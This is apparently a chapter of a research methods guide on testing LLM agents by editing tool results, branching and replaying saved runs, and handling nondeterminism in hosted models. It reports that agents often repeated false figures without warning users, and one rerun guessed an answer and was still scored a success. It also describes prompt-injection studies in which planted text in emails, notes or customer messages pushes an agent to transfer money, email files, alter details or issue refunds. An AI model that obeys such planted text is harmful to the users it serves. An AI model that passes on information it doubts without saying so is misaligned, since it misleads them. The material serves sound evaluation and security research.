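The basic experiment starts from a saved run. Suppose a user asks an agent whether a ferry line carried more passengers in 2024 than in 2023. The agent finds the 2023 figure, 410,000, and then searches for the 2024 figure. The search returns 460,000, so the correct conclusion is that traffic rose.

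The researcher keeps everything up to that second search, changes 460,000 to 360,000 and lets the agent continue. They do this many times, and equally often let it continue from the original result, which gives the experiment two arms. The agent's history differs between the arms only in that number, so if the agent concludes much more often in the altered arm that traffic fell, the number is the likely cause. If the tools also change files or databases, the researcher has to restore those before each continuation.

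*More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) used this design to test attacks. It cut recorded runs off at an intermediate step and inserted the attack into the tool's response.

Comparing the altered continuations with the original run, rather than with an unaltered arm, can mislead. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows this with a small artificial chain of four steps. One step retrieves a value, the last step acts on it, and the other two have no influence on the outcome. Mahale redraws a single step at random, reruns all later steps, and compares the average outcome with the original one. Redrawing the first step, which has no influence, appears to lower the outcome by 0.5, as much as redrawing the retrieval does, because a rerun from the first step also redraws the retrieval. An unaltered arm that starts from the same point solves this problem, since both arms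 then redraw the same later steps.

The comparison measures the total effect of the altered result. The false figure may go straight into the answer, or it may lead the agent to search for reasons why traffic fell and find pages that then change the answer. A researcher could separate these effects by holding the later steps fixed too, but Mahale warns that this can create a history the agent would rarely have produced.

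### Which change answers which question

| Change | Example | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| False content | The page gives 360,000 passengers | Whether the agent checks a plausible figure |
| Missing content | The search reports success, but the figure is blank | Whether the agent admits the gap or invents a number |
| Stale content | The page dates from early 2024 and gives a forecast | Whether the agent notices the date |
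| Error | "Search unavailable" | Whether the agent retries, looks elsewhere or tells the user |
| Delay | A timeout message after a long wait | Whether the agent repeats a call that may already have worked |
| Silent failure | A tool reports that it saved a file but saves nothing | Whether the agent checks its own actions |
| Embedded instruction | The page tells the agent to email the user's files to a stranger | Whether the agent obeys text from an outside source |

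*AgentRobustBench* (2026) lists several of these changes as candidates for future tests. For silent failures, it cites a bug report in which an agent made the same click at least four times in a row.

Small differences within one row of the table can matter a lot. The 68.0% rate that Yang and colleagues found for false search results applies only to plausible wrong answers. The rate was 36.9% when the false answer was an invented name or an absurd number, and 12.6% when it was the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. Researchers who report only that they "inserted false information" therefore leave out a large part of the design.

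Researchers can also vary how the requested value is missing from a tool result. With their main prompt, Sethi and colleagues found dishonest answers in 3.5% of cases when the result broke off before the value, 8.1% when the result was empty and 23.3% when a garbled string replaced the value. Each rate comes from only 86 requests, but the pattern suggests that the model is more likely to mislead the user when something appears where the answer should be.

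The model receives a tool's result as text and can't directly detect how long it took to arrive. A correct result delayed by three minutes is the same input as an immediate one, unless the program adds a timestamp or a timeout message. Experiments on delays therefore usually test the effect of those messages.

### AgentDojo and attacks hidden in tool results

Researchers have studied embedded instructions more systematically than most other changes, because attackers can use them. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its emails, web pages and bank records contain placeholders where a researcher can insert an attacker's text. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while an attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account.

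The researchers combined 97 user tasks with a set of attackers' goals to make 629 security cases. The agent chooses its own tool calls, which read and change the simulated data. Ordinary code then checks the data to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because an instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Each task can also run without an attack, as the unaltered arm.

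The models of the time completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. The main attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it addressed both the model and the user by the right names, and in 23.7% when it called the model Claude. Attacks worked best near the end of a tool's output. Anyone who plants text in a tool result should therefore publish its exact wording and position.

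These rates describe models from 2024, and a newer model can resist such attacks but still be vulnerable to others. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a workshop announcement from planning notes. An attacker could hide text in the notes telling the agent to print "HACKED", and an agent that obeyed would obviously have abandoned its task. If the hidden text instead told the agent to change the start time from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m., the announcement would look normal but have one wrong detail.

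Gong and colleagues tested seven models on ordinary language tasks and on agent tasks from AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, with three attack attempts per task. In both settings, attacks that asked for a subtly wrong result succeeded more often than standard attacks against every model. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist embedded instructions, the success rate rose from 3.2% to 36.7%. A low success rate for standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will resist planted instructions in general.

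### False and misleading search results

Most bad search results contain no instructions for the agent. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) varied only the text the search returned, keeping the agent's prompt, tools and settings the same. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, and scored the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one from 0 to 100.

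| Text returned by the search | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct evidence | 44.8 | 65.8 |
| No evidence | 22.3 | 52.7 |
| Passages from the wrong pages | 4.7 | 2.8 |

The middle row, the "no evidence" arm, is the most useful feature of this design because it shows that these agents would have done better with a search tool that returned nothing than with one that returned wrong passages. Comparing only correct and wrong passages would show that bad results do harm, as expected. Some of the harm may come from the limit of eight steps per question, since GPT-4o used 7.81 on average when the passages were wrong and may often have run out.

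The agents could recover from a single bad result. When only the first search misled Qwen2.5-7B and later searches worked normally, it scored 39.1, well above its score with no evidence. The models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the three arms would work equally well with a new model.

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, found that models recovered much less from one false article. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. In the altered arm, the first search returned a detailed but false article as its top result, while later searches worked normally. Six models answered 587 questions, ten times each per arm. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3's from 48.4% to 16.7%.

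The models could have found the correct answers, since a small sample of people using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article and 93% with it. GPT-5 made about the same number of tool calls in both arms (6.45 and 6.61 on average), so it apparently didn't respond to the contradiction by searching more. The study only tested the false article at the top of the results, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from its position.

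Shah and Ozgur's result may differ from Zhang and colleagues' because the two studies used different kinds of misleading text. Zhang and colleagues used real passages about the wrong subject, whereas the article Shah and Ozgur used answered the question directly, with invented statistics and quotations.

Yang and colleagues also altered the output of a code tool, multiplying every number a program printed by a fixed factor. When the error was fairly small, agents gave a corrupted number as their answer in 35.5% of cases. For two Qwen models, the final reasoning mentioned a problem or conflict with the tool's output in 88% and 96% of the runs where they gave the false number. Yet across the search and code experiments, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user. Scoring only the final answer would miss this difference between noticing a problem and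 reporting it, so it's worth also recording the number of tool calls and any warnings.

### Is 15 against 5 a real difference?

Suppose the researcher in the ferry example runs 50 continuations in each arm. In 15 of the altered continuations and 5 of the unaltered ones, the agent wrongly concludes that traffic fell. The rates are 30% and 10%, a difference of 20 percentage points.

The standard error estimates how much this difference would typically vary if the researcher repeated the experiment with new continuations:

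```
standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50  +  0.10 × 0.90 / 50)
               = √(0.0042 + 0.0018)
               ≈ 0.08
```

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the difference, from roughly 0.05 to 0.35. It excludes zero, so the false figure probably did make the wrong conclusion more common, but the interval is too wide for most comparisons between models. With 200 continuations per arm and the same rates, it would narrow to about 0.12 to 0.28.

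The unaltered arm also helps researchers avoid overstating the effect. If they reported that the agent was misled in 30% of cases, they would be counting mistakes it makes even without the false figure. Subtracting the error rate in the unaltered arm gives an estimated effect of 20 percentage points.

### Fifty continuations are not fifty tasks

This interval applies to one saved run of one question. The agent may have been unusually easy to mislead because it had already read that ferry traffic was declining. More continuations from the same point would make the estimate for this run more precise, but they wouldn't show what happens with other questions.

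Suppose the researcher wants to know the average effect of a false figure across many questions, and the true effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25. If chance variation within each question is similar to that in the ferry example, the same 100 continuations give very different precision depending on how the researcher divides them:

| Questions | Continuations per arm for each question | Standard error of the average effect |
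|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.09 |

The researcher can't calculate the 0.26 from a single question's data, because those data don't show how questions differ. The calculated standard error would still be 0.08. For a claim about agents in general, most of the budget should therefore go to more questions. Many continuations of one run are better for explaining why an agent went wrong in that run.

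Even separate questions may be too similar to count as independent. Sethi and colleagues had 688 requests from 16 fictional domains, such as banking and flights, and the requests in each domain shared a template. They therefore resampled whole domains to calculate their intervals, which gave 8.05% to 20.75% for their main rate of 14.10%. Treating all 688 requests as independent would have given an interval less than half as wide, about 11.5% to 16.7%. Yang and colleagues similarly resampled whole questions, keeping all the runs of each question together.

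An effect of zero in a single run needs the same caution. In Mahale's artificial chain, the retrieved value affects the outcome both directly and through the last step. In about one run in ten, the last step happens to reverse the value, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the researcher replays such a run with the same randomness, changing the retrieved value does not change the outcome, although it does in the other runs.

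Researchers should also decide in advance where to branch, for example at the first result that contains the figure needed for the answer. If they choose runs in which the agent already seemed to accept information too readily, they will probably overestimate the effect.

### Controls

A provider may update a model during an experiment, and live search results change too. If a researcher runs all 50 altered continuations on Monday and all 50 unaltered ones on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could create the whole difference between the two arms. Running the continuations in pairs, one from each arm, with a random order within each pair, spreads such changes evenly across the arms.

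**The experiment should include an unchanged arm, and a harmless edit may also help.** If a second model rewrites a page to insert a false figure, it may also make the text shorter or clearer. In a third arm, the same model could rewrite the page but keep the correct figure. Comparing the two rewritten arms then comes closer to measuring the effect of the false figure alone.

**Confirm that the model read the altered text.** In a branching experiment, the researcher can search the next request for the false figure. When the agent chooses its own searches from the start, it may never receive the altered text. Yang and colleagues tested four of the strongest models on 90 questions and found large differences:

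| Model | Received the false answer | Repeated it, of those cases | Repeated it, of all 90 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.0% | 59.3% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.2% | 49.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.3% | 52.0% | 43.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100.0% | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. Sonnet 5 has the highest rate of the four in one column and is tied for the lowest in the next. The intervals overlap, so neither ranking is firm, but researchers should report both rates. The rate among cases that received the false answer describes how a model treats bad information, but if the model skips the search on easy questions, this rate covers only the harder ones. The rate for all questions also reflects how often the model encounters the bad information.

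Any person or model that scores the answers should see them in mixed order and without condition names, so that the judge doesn't know which condition each answer came from.

### What researchers can still change in a hosted tool

Researchers can't intercept a hosted tool's results before they reach the model, but they can change the tool's settings or the material it reads. Both methods are less precise than editing a result, because each tends to change something else too.

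| Lever | What it changes | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain lists | Which sites the search may return | Other pages fill the gap, and some may repeat the blocked information |
| Location | Which results the search favours | Possibly every result, including its language |
| Search limit | Causes a real error once the agent exceeds it | The agent also has less information |
| Cache-only search | Whether the tool uses live pages | The age and selection of all the pages |
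| Page on the researcher's own site | The exact text of one source | The model sees an unfamiliar address, perhaps with no competing sources |
| Document in a file-search store | The exact text of one document | The edit may affect which passages the search retrieves |
| File in a container | The data that the model's code reads | The model may also see the file outside the container |

Researchers can use domain lists to remove a source or, less reliably, to produce an empty result. With Anthropic's tool, they could get an empty result by limiting the search to a site with no pages on the subject. OpenAI accepts up to 100 allowed or blocked domains. A very long list can make Anthropic's search fail with an error, which would add a second change to the experiment.

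Researchers can easily cause a genuine error with Anthropic's `max_uses` setting. If the limit is one search and Claude tries a second, it receives the error code `max_uses_exceeded`. With dynamic filtering, the model-written code fails instead, so turning filtering off keeps the error the same. Because the limit also leaves the agent with less information, a useful comparison is an arm in which the prompt asks for only one search and no error occurs.

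OpenAI's cache-only setting, `external_web_access: false`, works only with the current `web_search` tool. The older `web_search_preview` ignores it and behaves as if live access were on. A researcher who used the older tool to compare cached and live search would run live search in both arms and might report that live access made no difference.

Researchers have the most control over what a hosted web tool reads when the page is on their own site. They can publish two versions of the ferry page at equally neutral addresses and ask the agent to open one. This is safer than editing a single page, because the tool may use a cached copy of the old version. The site's log will record most visits, but the tool can also give the model a cached copy without visiting the site.

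For search, the researcher can add the site to the allowed domains, but must first check that the tool can find the page. Anthropic's search filter can include a path, such as `example.com/version-a`, but its web fetch tool matches only whole domains, so an entry with a path never matches. Other people may also find the page, so the false information should be about an invented company or place.

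With file search, the researcher can create two copies of a document that differ in one figure and put each in a separate store, one for each arm of the experiment. The edited passage may rank differently in the search, so the log should include the retrieved passages to check that the agent received the figure in both arms.

For code tools, OpenAI lets researchers upload a file to a container. It also automatically copies any file in the model's input there, but the model may then read the figures without running code. Uploading the file only to the container avoids this. Researchers can put a false figure in a spreadsheet to test whether the agent checks its data. This doesn't reproduce Yang and colleagues' faulty calculator, because the hosted tool still calculates correctly. Researchers can also cause some real failures, for example by giving a container with 1 GB of memory a file that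 needs more.

### Editing a hosted result in the conversation history

Anthropic's API rejects altered search results, but it returns some other hosted results, such as pages from its web fetch tool, as plain text. A researcher could try to edit that text before sending the conversation back. Anthropic's documentation tells developers to send a paused response back unchanged, but doesn't specify whether the API checks the text of a fetched page. The sources don't establish whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google accepts edited plain-text results, or whether the model would receive the edited text.

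A researcher can run a short test to check whether the model reads an edited tool result. They fetch a harmless page, replace one word in the saved result with a code word, send the history back and ask the model which word appears at that point. An error means the API rejects the edit. If the model gives the code word, it read the edited text, and if it gives the original word, the provider may have restored its own copy. The researcher should repeat the test during the experiment, since a provider could change undocumented behaviour without notice.

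Even if the edit works, it usually comes too late to affect the model's first answer, because the model has read the original page and written that answer before the researcher receives the result. Changing the history then tests how the model answers a follow-up question with its earlier answer still in the conversation. It would be better to branch from a response that pauses after the fetch but before the answer, but the researcher can't choose when a pause happens.

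## Replaying a run

The branching experiments in the previous section replay a run up to one tool result and then let the agent continue. Researchers also call several other procedures "replay", including one in which neither the agent nor its tools run.

### Four things called replay

The agent in the ferry example searched for two years of figures and told the user that ferry traffic had risen. A researcher who says they replayed this run may have done any of four things.

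They may have reread the saved record step by step. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), which describes an open-source recorder for agent runs, calls this forensic replay. If the record is accurate, this kind of replay can show that the second search returned 460,000.

The researchers may have restarted their own program and fed it every recorded model output and tool result. The model doesn't run during this kind of replay, so getting the same answer isn't evidence that the model would write it again. The replay tests the researchers' own code, such as the part that extracts the passenger figures for scoring.

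The researchers may have run the model again but given it the recorded tool results. If the agent's answer is now that traffic fell, a change in the search results can't be the reason.

Researchers may also have replayed a run by running everything again, with live searches. If the answer changes, the cause could be the model, the web or chance. But only this kind of replay can show whether the finding still holds under current conditions.

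| Kind of replay | What stays fixed | What runs again | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Everything | Nothing | What the record contains |
| Serving all recorded outputs | Model outputs and tool results | The researcher's code | Whether that code handles the run correctly |
| Rerunning the model on recorded tool results | Tool results | The model and the code | How much the model varies when its tools return the same material |
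| Rerunning everything | The task and settings | The model, tools and code | Whether the finding still holds |

Researchers can also switch from recorded results to live execution partway through a replay. The system in *AgentRewind* (2026) replays recorded model outputs and tool results up to a checkpoint, restores the agent's files from a saved copy, and runs everything after the checkpoint live.

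### When the model makes a call nobody recorded

Recorded tool results are only useful while the model keeps making the recorded calls. If the original agent searched for "ferry passengers 2024" and the new one searches for "ferry annual report 2024", the record has no result to return. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), Khatchadourian points out that a list of saved responses isn't enough and that the experiment needs an explicit rule for unrecorded calls. There are three main options.

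By default, NovaFabric stops a rerun that departs from the original. This is the safest rule, but it leaves a sample of the runs that behaved most like the original. If 40 of 100 reruns stop, the results from the other 60 will make the agent look more consistent than it is. Researchers should report how many runs stopped and where.

**Serving the nearest match** lets the run continue, but the model may receive a result recorded for a different request. If it searches for the 2022 figure and gets the 2023 page, its next steps may look confused only because of the mismatch. This rule is reasonable when the difference between the requests can't affect what the tool does. Khatchadourian cites the order of fields in a JSON input as a harmless difference and a changed account number as one that usually matters.

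**Running the tool live** gives the model a real answer to its question, but the run then mixes recorded material with a result from a later date. The tool may also act on the world, for example by sending an email a second time. NovaFabric therefore requires separate permission for calls that could change something. It also has a permissive setting that continues the run after a mismatch, and some model calls may then go to the real provider. A researcher who uses this setting needs to check the list of mismatches before describing a run as replayed from the record.

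Most calls in a replayed run may be missing from the recording. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, reran a hosted model on customer service tasks. Of 56 model calls, 52 had already left the recorded path, so they could compare only about one call per run with the original. For searches, a fixed corpus is often more practical than a list of saved results, because researchers can run new queries on the same documents.

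### Why hosted models vary at temperature 0

Hosted models often give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. At 0, the model always takes the most probable token, which should make its output repeatable.

One cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. Imagine a computer that keeps only three digits:

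```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  →  100 + 0.4  →  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  →  100 + 0.8  →  101
```

A language model performs a great many such additions for every token. Providers process requests from several customers together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order in which the processor adds the numbers. The same request may therefore produce slightly different probabilities when the service is busy. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this as a main reason that hosted models' outputs vary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) adds that successive requests may go to different processors. Its example of the variation is the probabilities that GPT-4.1 returned over two weeks for the prompt "x".

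Most of these differences are too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that changes the context for everything it writes afterwards. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation across several processors, models and batch sizes, and found it negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A replayed agent is therefore most likely to act differently at steps where its options had similar probabilities, and these may be the steps a researcher wants to study.

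Some software makes a model's output identical across batch sizes, with some loss of speed, but an API customer can't install it on the provider's machines. The customer may not be able to set the temperature either. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 doesn't accept the setting. In that study, three runs of GPT-5 each had a success rate close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three for only 33 of the 43 requirements. So an average can be much more repeatable than the individual outputs behind it.

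Some APIs accept a seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests, with the same seed and at temperature 1, to a model hosted by another company. They could compare four pairs of outputs, and none matched, whereas a server they controlled reproduced all 34 calls exactly. The sample is tiny, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed without any notice. That possibility is a reason to test a seed before relying on it.

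Running a model on one's own server doesn't guarantee repeatable output. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) ran two Qwen models at temperature 0 on a single graphics processor and restarted each from the middle of its own runs. Half of the larger model's restarts repeated the original run's remaining actions exactly. The smaller model, which used a different compression format, departed from the original in 90% to 96% of cases. Researchers who set the temperature to 0 therefore still need to measure how repeatable the output is.

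### Small differences over thirty steps

Even a very consistent model may not repeat a long run. Suppose each step of a 30-step run matches the original with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that the whole run matches is:

```
0.98^30 ≈ 0.55
```

Nearly half of the reruns would differ at some step. For 95% of them to match throughout, each step would have to match about 99.8% of the time. These figures assume that steps are independent, but real steps aren't, since an ambiguous task may make several of them uncertain at once. After the first mismatch, the model also receives a different history, so the remaining steps no longer repeat the original ones under the same conditions.

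The result also depends on what counts as a match. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on two invented financial tasks. In one task, the agent investigated a data problem and then chose whether to fix it automatically, escalate it or quarantine the data. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, ran three times on each of 50 cases. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%.

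Not all of those differences were harmless changes of order. In a case about a negative trade price, all three runs ended in "quarantine", but one also called the tool that escalates a problem to a person. In three cases, another model, GPT-OSS 20B, called the same tools in the same order every time, but its decisions differed between runs.

Khatchadourian also found weaknesses in the records. When the program couldn't find a decision in the model's answer, it filled in the last option, which for this task was "quarantine". The records don't show when this happened, so some of the agreement may come from this default. The logs also listed a temperature of 0 for the Claude runs, although the program had never sent Anthropic a temperature. Saving each request exactly as sent prevents this second error.

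Repeated runs can also agree completely when their records are missing tool calls. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) deleted the first tool call from each of 48 recorded runs, and the repeated runs still agreed completely because they all had the same gap. Checking for the tools each task required found 24 of the 48 missing calls. Comparing the records with a second log, written as each tool finished, found all 48.

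Runs are also less likely to all agree as their number grows. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree in 73% of cases, but eight runs in only 43%. Two models' rates of complete agreement are therefore comparable only if both ran the same number of times.

### Replaying up to a failure

Suppose an agent fails, the researcher changes its instructions, and the next run succeeds. The change may have helped, or the second run may have succeeded by chance.

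Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much chance can affect whether a failure recurs. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks, using a DeepSeek model at temperature 0, and collected 536 failures. Rerunning the whole task reproduced the failure in 68.0% of attempts. When they replayed the recorded steps up to the failure and ran the rest live, the rate rose to 80.8%.

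Replays improved results more when they reused more recorded steps. The improvement was 9.8 percentage points in the 71% of cases where the failure came so early that the replay could reuse only two or three steps, and 25.7 points where it could reuse nine or more. After the failure point, the replay still called live tools. In one case, Wikipedia's API had answered the original request but rejected the new one because of a rate limit.

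Successes were even less stable than failures. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything, and 39 of them failed at least once. A researcher who tests a change on one successful run could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the change broke the agent.

They also describe a rerun that succeeded for the wrong reason. The task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the pages the agents opened didn't contain the data. In one rerun, the agents answered 30% and acknowledged that they had relied on general weather patterns. The benchmark accepted the answer, so the score changed from failure to success although the agents still hadn't found the evidence.

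In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) use recorded steps to test changes to a tool. In one of their six recorded failures, a user asks to trade about $1,000 of a stock, and the agent sells 1,000 shares worth about $190,000. To test a repaired tool, their system takes the model's original request from the record and runs the repaired tool on it. They call this cut-point replay, because the researcher chooses where to cut between recorded and live steps. For all six failures, the test rejected the faulty tool and accepted the repaired one.

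Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to see which ones the tests would detect. The tests caught 51. Another 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and 31 changed details that the tests were designed not to check. A comparison test that served every result from the record, including the tool's own, caught none of the 192 because the tool never ran. To test a component, a researcher has to run it live instead of replaying its recorded results.

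When Chawla and Koul replayed all the recorded outputs 20 times, the runs were identical. This shows that the recorder works, but not that a hosted model would produce the same outputs again, because they used a simple program in place of a model throughout. The system also can't yet handle tool calls that run in parallel. It stops if a recorded step occurs more or fewer times than before, but it doesn't detect when the same steps occur in a different order.

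*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses partial replay to find the step that caused a failure. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but the agent commits to it one step earlier, when it decides to refund the order.

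Shah's method keeps the steps before a chosen point, has the model make that decision again, and runs everything after it live, many times. An early, irrelevant step can seem to matter in this test, as in Mahale's artificial chain, because the decisive step after it is also rerun. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome. This rule found the right step on an artificial three-step chain with a known cause.

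The rule can't divide responsibility when two mistakes together cause a failure, so Shah uses a second method that averages each step's effect over different combinations of fixed and redrawn steps. In a test where two steps were equally responsible, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45 and gave the third almost nothing. These checks show that the methods work on simple systems where the answer is known, but not how accurate they are on real agents, and Shah's demonstrations used simulated tools. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that Shah proposes reporting how often replayed actions match the originals but gives no figure.

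### Giving one model another model's record

If a log shows how a small model fixed a software bug, a researcher could try to compare it with a larger model by replacing one of its steps with the larger model's output. This avoids a new run, but it assumes that the rest of the recorded run would have continued as before.

Gonuguntla tested this assumption in about 900 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Gonuguntla stopped each run 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the files by repeating the recorded commands in a new container, and continued with the same model or the other one. The same-model continuations show how much would have changed without switching models.

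When the switch came early, 74% to 77% of the runs departed from the record at the next action, compared with 6% to 35% when the same model continued. On average, 3% to 8% of the remaining recorded steps came before the first difference. After a late switch, the share was 34% to 39%, so most of the remaining record still described a situation that the new model never reached.

Switching models changed whether the agent fixed the bug in five cases, while none of the 359 same-model continuations changed that outcome. Predictions based on the two models' separate logs missed all three successes that followed a switch and included two that didn't happen. This evidence about bug fixes is limited because the agent fixed at most 3% of the bugs in the original runs. The evidence about actions is much stronger, so researchers who want to compare models need to run each one live from the switch onwards.

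### What a saved state leaves out

To continue from the middle of a run, a researcher has to restore the agent's environment as well as its conversation. A saved state can look complete but omit something that affects the rest of the run.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restoring a saved state reproduces the original run, using a fixed script instead of a language model. They saved 24 states from a benchmark whose tools fail at random, then restored five copies of each and let the script continue. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the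 original.

Comparing restored copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem. Comparing final scores would not have revealed it either, because the script retried each call until it worked and the scores were the same in every case. In a branching experiment, researchers should therefore also compare some of the unaltered continuations with the original run, step by step.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found similar gaps in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They took the recorded code from 71 failed runs by an old version of GPT-4o and executed it four times per run, for 284 attempts, without calling a model. In half the attempts, they used the original settings as far as they could reconstruct them. In the other half, they also reset the random number generator before every step.

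The researchers accepted a replay if its printed output, database changes and test results matched the original in both attempts. Of the 71 runs, 42 passed with the reconstructed settings and 68 with the resets. Most of the difference was in printed text, often the expiry time of a login token. When they ignored the printed text, 66 and 70 runs passed, respectively.

The strict standard is the better choice because a live model reads the printed text and might react to it. Even so, it missed some differences. In one run, both replay methods passed every check. The researchers then requested a password reset code after each replay. The requests and visible responses were identical, but the apps stored different data because the random number generators were at different positions. In another test on the same run, a request with a login token succeeded after one replay and failed after the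 other.

An agent could behave differently when continued from each of these two states, and the log would not show why. This matters when the two arms of an experiment start from separately restored states. Researchers can reduce the risk by restoring both the same way, including the random number generator.

### The grader can vary too

If a researcher reruns an agent and its score falls, the agent may not be the reason. *MiroEval* (Ye, Hu et al., 2026) used language models to grade reports by commercial research agents. For four of the agents, the models graded the same finished reports on 30 tasks three times.

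The overall scores were stable, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.6 points out of 100, and the ranking of the four systems did not change. The factuality scores varied more. Gemini's reports scored 73.7, 70.0 and 72.7, although their text was the same each time. Ye and colleagues think the likely cause is that the grader checks claims by searching the live web.

The agents ran only once, so these figures don't measure how much their reports would vary between runs. That variation would add to the grader's. Before attributing a three-point drop in factuality to an agent, a researcher should grade one fixed set of reports several times. Grading the original runs and the reruns together, in mixed order, also helps, because changes on the web then affect both.

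### Replaying a run with hosted tools

With hosted tools, the researcher can still replay their own code by serving it the saved API responses. This costs nothing, works offline and is a good way to test a log parser or a new scoring rule. Rerunning the model on recorded tool results is much harder, because the researcher can't intervene between a hosted call and its result.

The researcher can send back a saved conversation. Anthropic's encrypted search results go back unchanged, so Claude can read them again without a new search. A researcher could send the saved ferry conversation 50 times with the question "Did traffic rise or fall?" and measure how much the answers vary while the search results stay the same. However, Claude's original answer is also in the conversation and will probably influence the new ones. Claude may also search again, so the researcher should tell it not to and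 check each response for new searches.

OpenAI's documented record of a web search leaves out the page text, so a researcher who sends the record back can't tell which text, if any, the model receives the second time. Saved passages from file search are more useful because the researcher can serve them from a stub.

Asking the original question again in a new conversation starts a new search, even if every setting is identical. The model may write a different query, the search index may have changed, and a website may refuse a request it answered before. Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes rerunning a hosted model as "a new experiment". The phrase fits hosted search even better, because both the model and its sources can change, and one new run can't show which of them changed. If a result matters, it's better to run the task many times at the start of the study and again later, then compare the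 two sets.

Hosted containers expire, at OpenAI after as little as 20 minutes without use, and a saved conversation may then refer to files that no longer exist. A researcher who kept the files can upload them to a new container or repeat the recorded commands on their own machine. When Gonuguntla repeated 11,702 commands, 99.99% gave the same return code as before. But those runs used fixed machine images, which researchers can't download for hosted containers. Commands that download files or contact other services may also behave differently the second time.

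Changes to models and tools can make a run impossible to replay. Anthropic keeps older tool versions available, but they help with a replay only while a model that supports them is also available. Anthropic's text editor, for example, has one version for Claude 4 and later models and another for earlier ones, so moving an old run to a new model means changing the tool as well. The web index behind a search tool can also change even if the researcher uses the same dated version of the tool.

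The response alone may not identify which version of the code execution tool a run used. When model-written code calls a tool, Anthropic's response always labels the caller `code_execution_20260120`, even if the request used the May 2026 version. Researchers who save only the responses could rerun the experiment with the wrong version, so they need to save the requests too.

If the provider withdraws the model or the tool version, researchers can no longer rerun the original setup. They can still use the record to rescore the answers, search the queries for signs of leaked test answers, and run the model's saved code on the original data. They can also build a client-defined tool that returns the saved full text of pages from Anthropic's web fetch tool to another model, as long as they describe the result as a new experiment. Scheduling reruns of the original model during the study is safer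 than waiting for a reviewer to ask for them.

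## Testing whether a substitute can stand for the hosted tool

A fixed corpus or a client-defined search makes an experiment easier to control, but researchers often want their findings to apply to agents that use a provider's live tools. They have to test whether a finding carries over, and the result can depend on how they built the substitute.

### Building and searching a fixed corpus

BrowseComp's questions come with answers but not with the pages that support them, so anyone who wants to use the questions offline has to find those pages first. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 all 1,266 questions with their answers and had it search the web for evidence. o3 failed on 124 questions, and the researchers dropped another 137 because they couldn't download every page it cited. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence for the remaining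 questions and searching for more where it was incomplete. In the end, 830 questions had complete evidence.

A corpus with only the right pages would make searching too easy. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, sent those to a Google search service and collected up to 100 results for each. The corpus has 100,195 documents. The team left out questions whose evidence it couldn't download, although agents searching the live web also encounter pages they can't download.

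*RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing collection, MS MARCO V2.1, which contains 10,960,555 web pages from Microsoft's search engine Bing. The 84 test questions come from Bing's search logs. The agent can search the collection and fetch whole pages from it.

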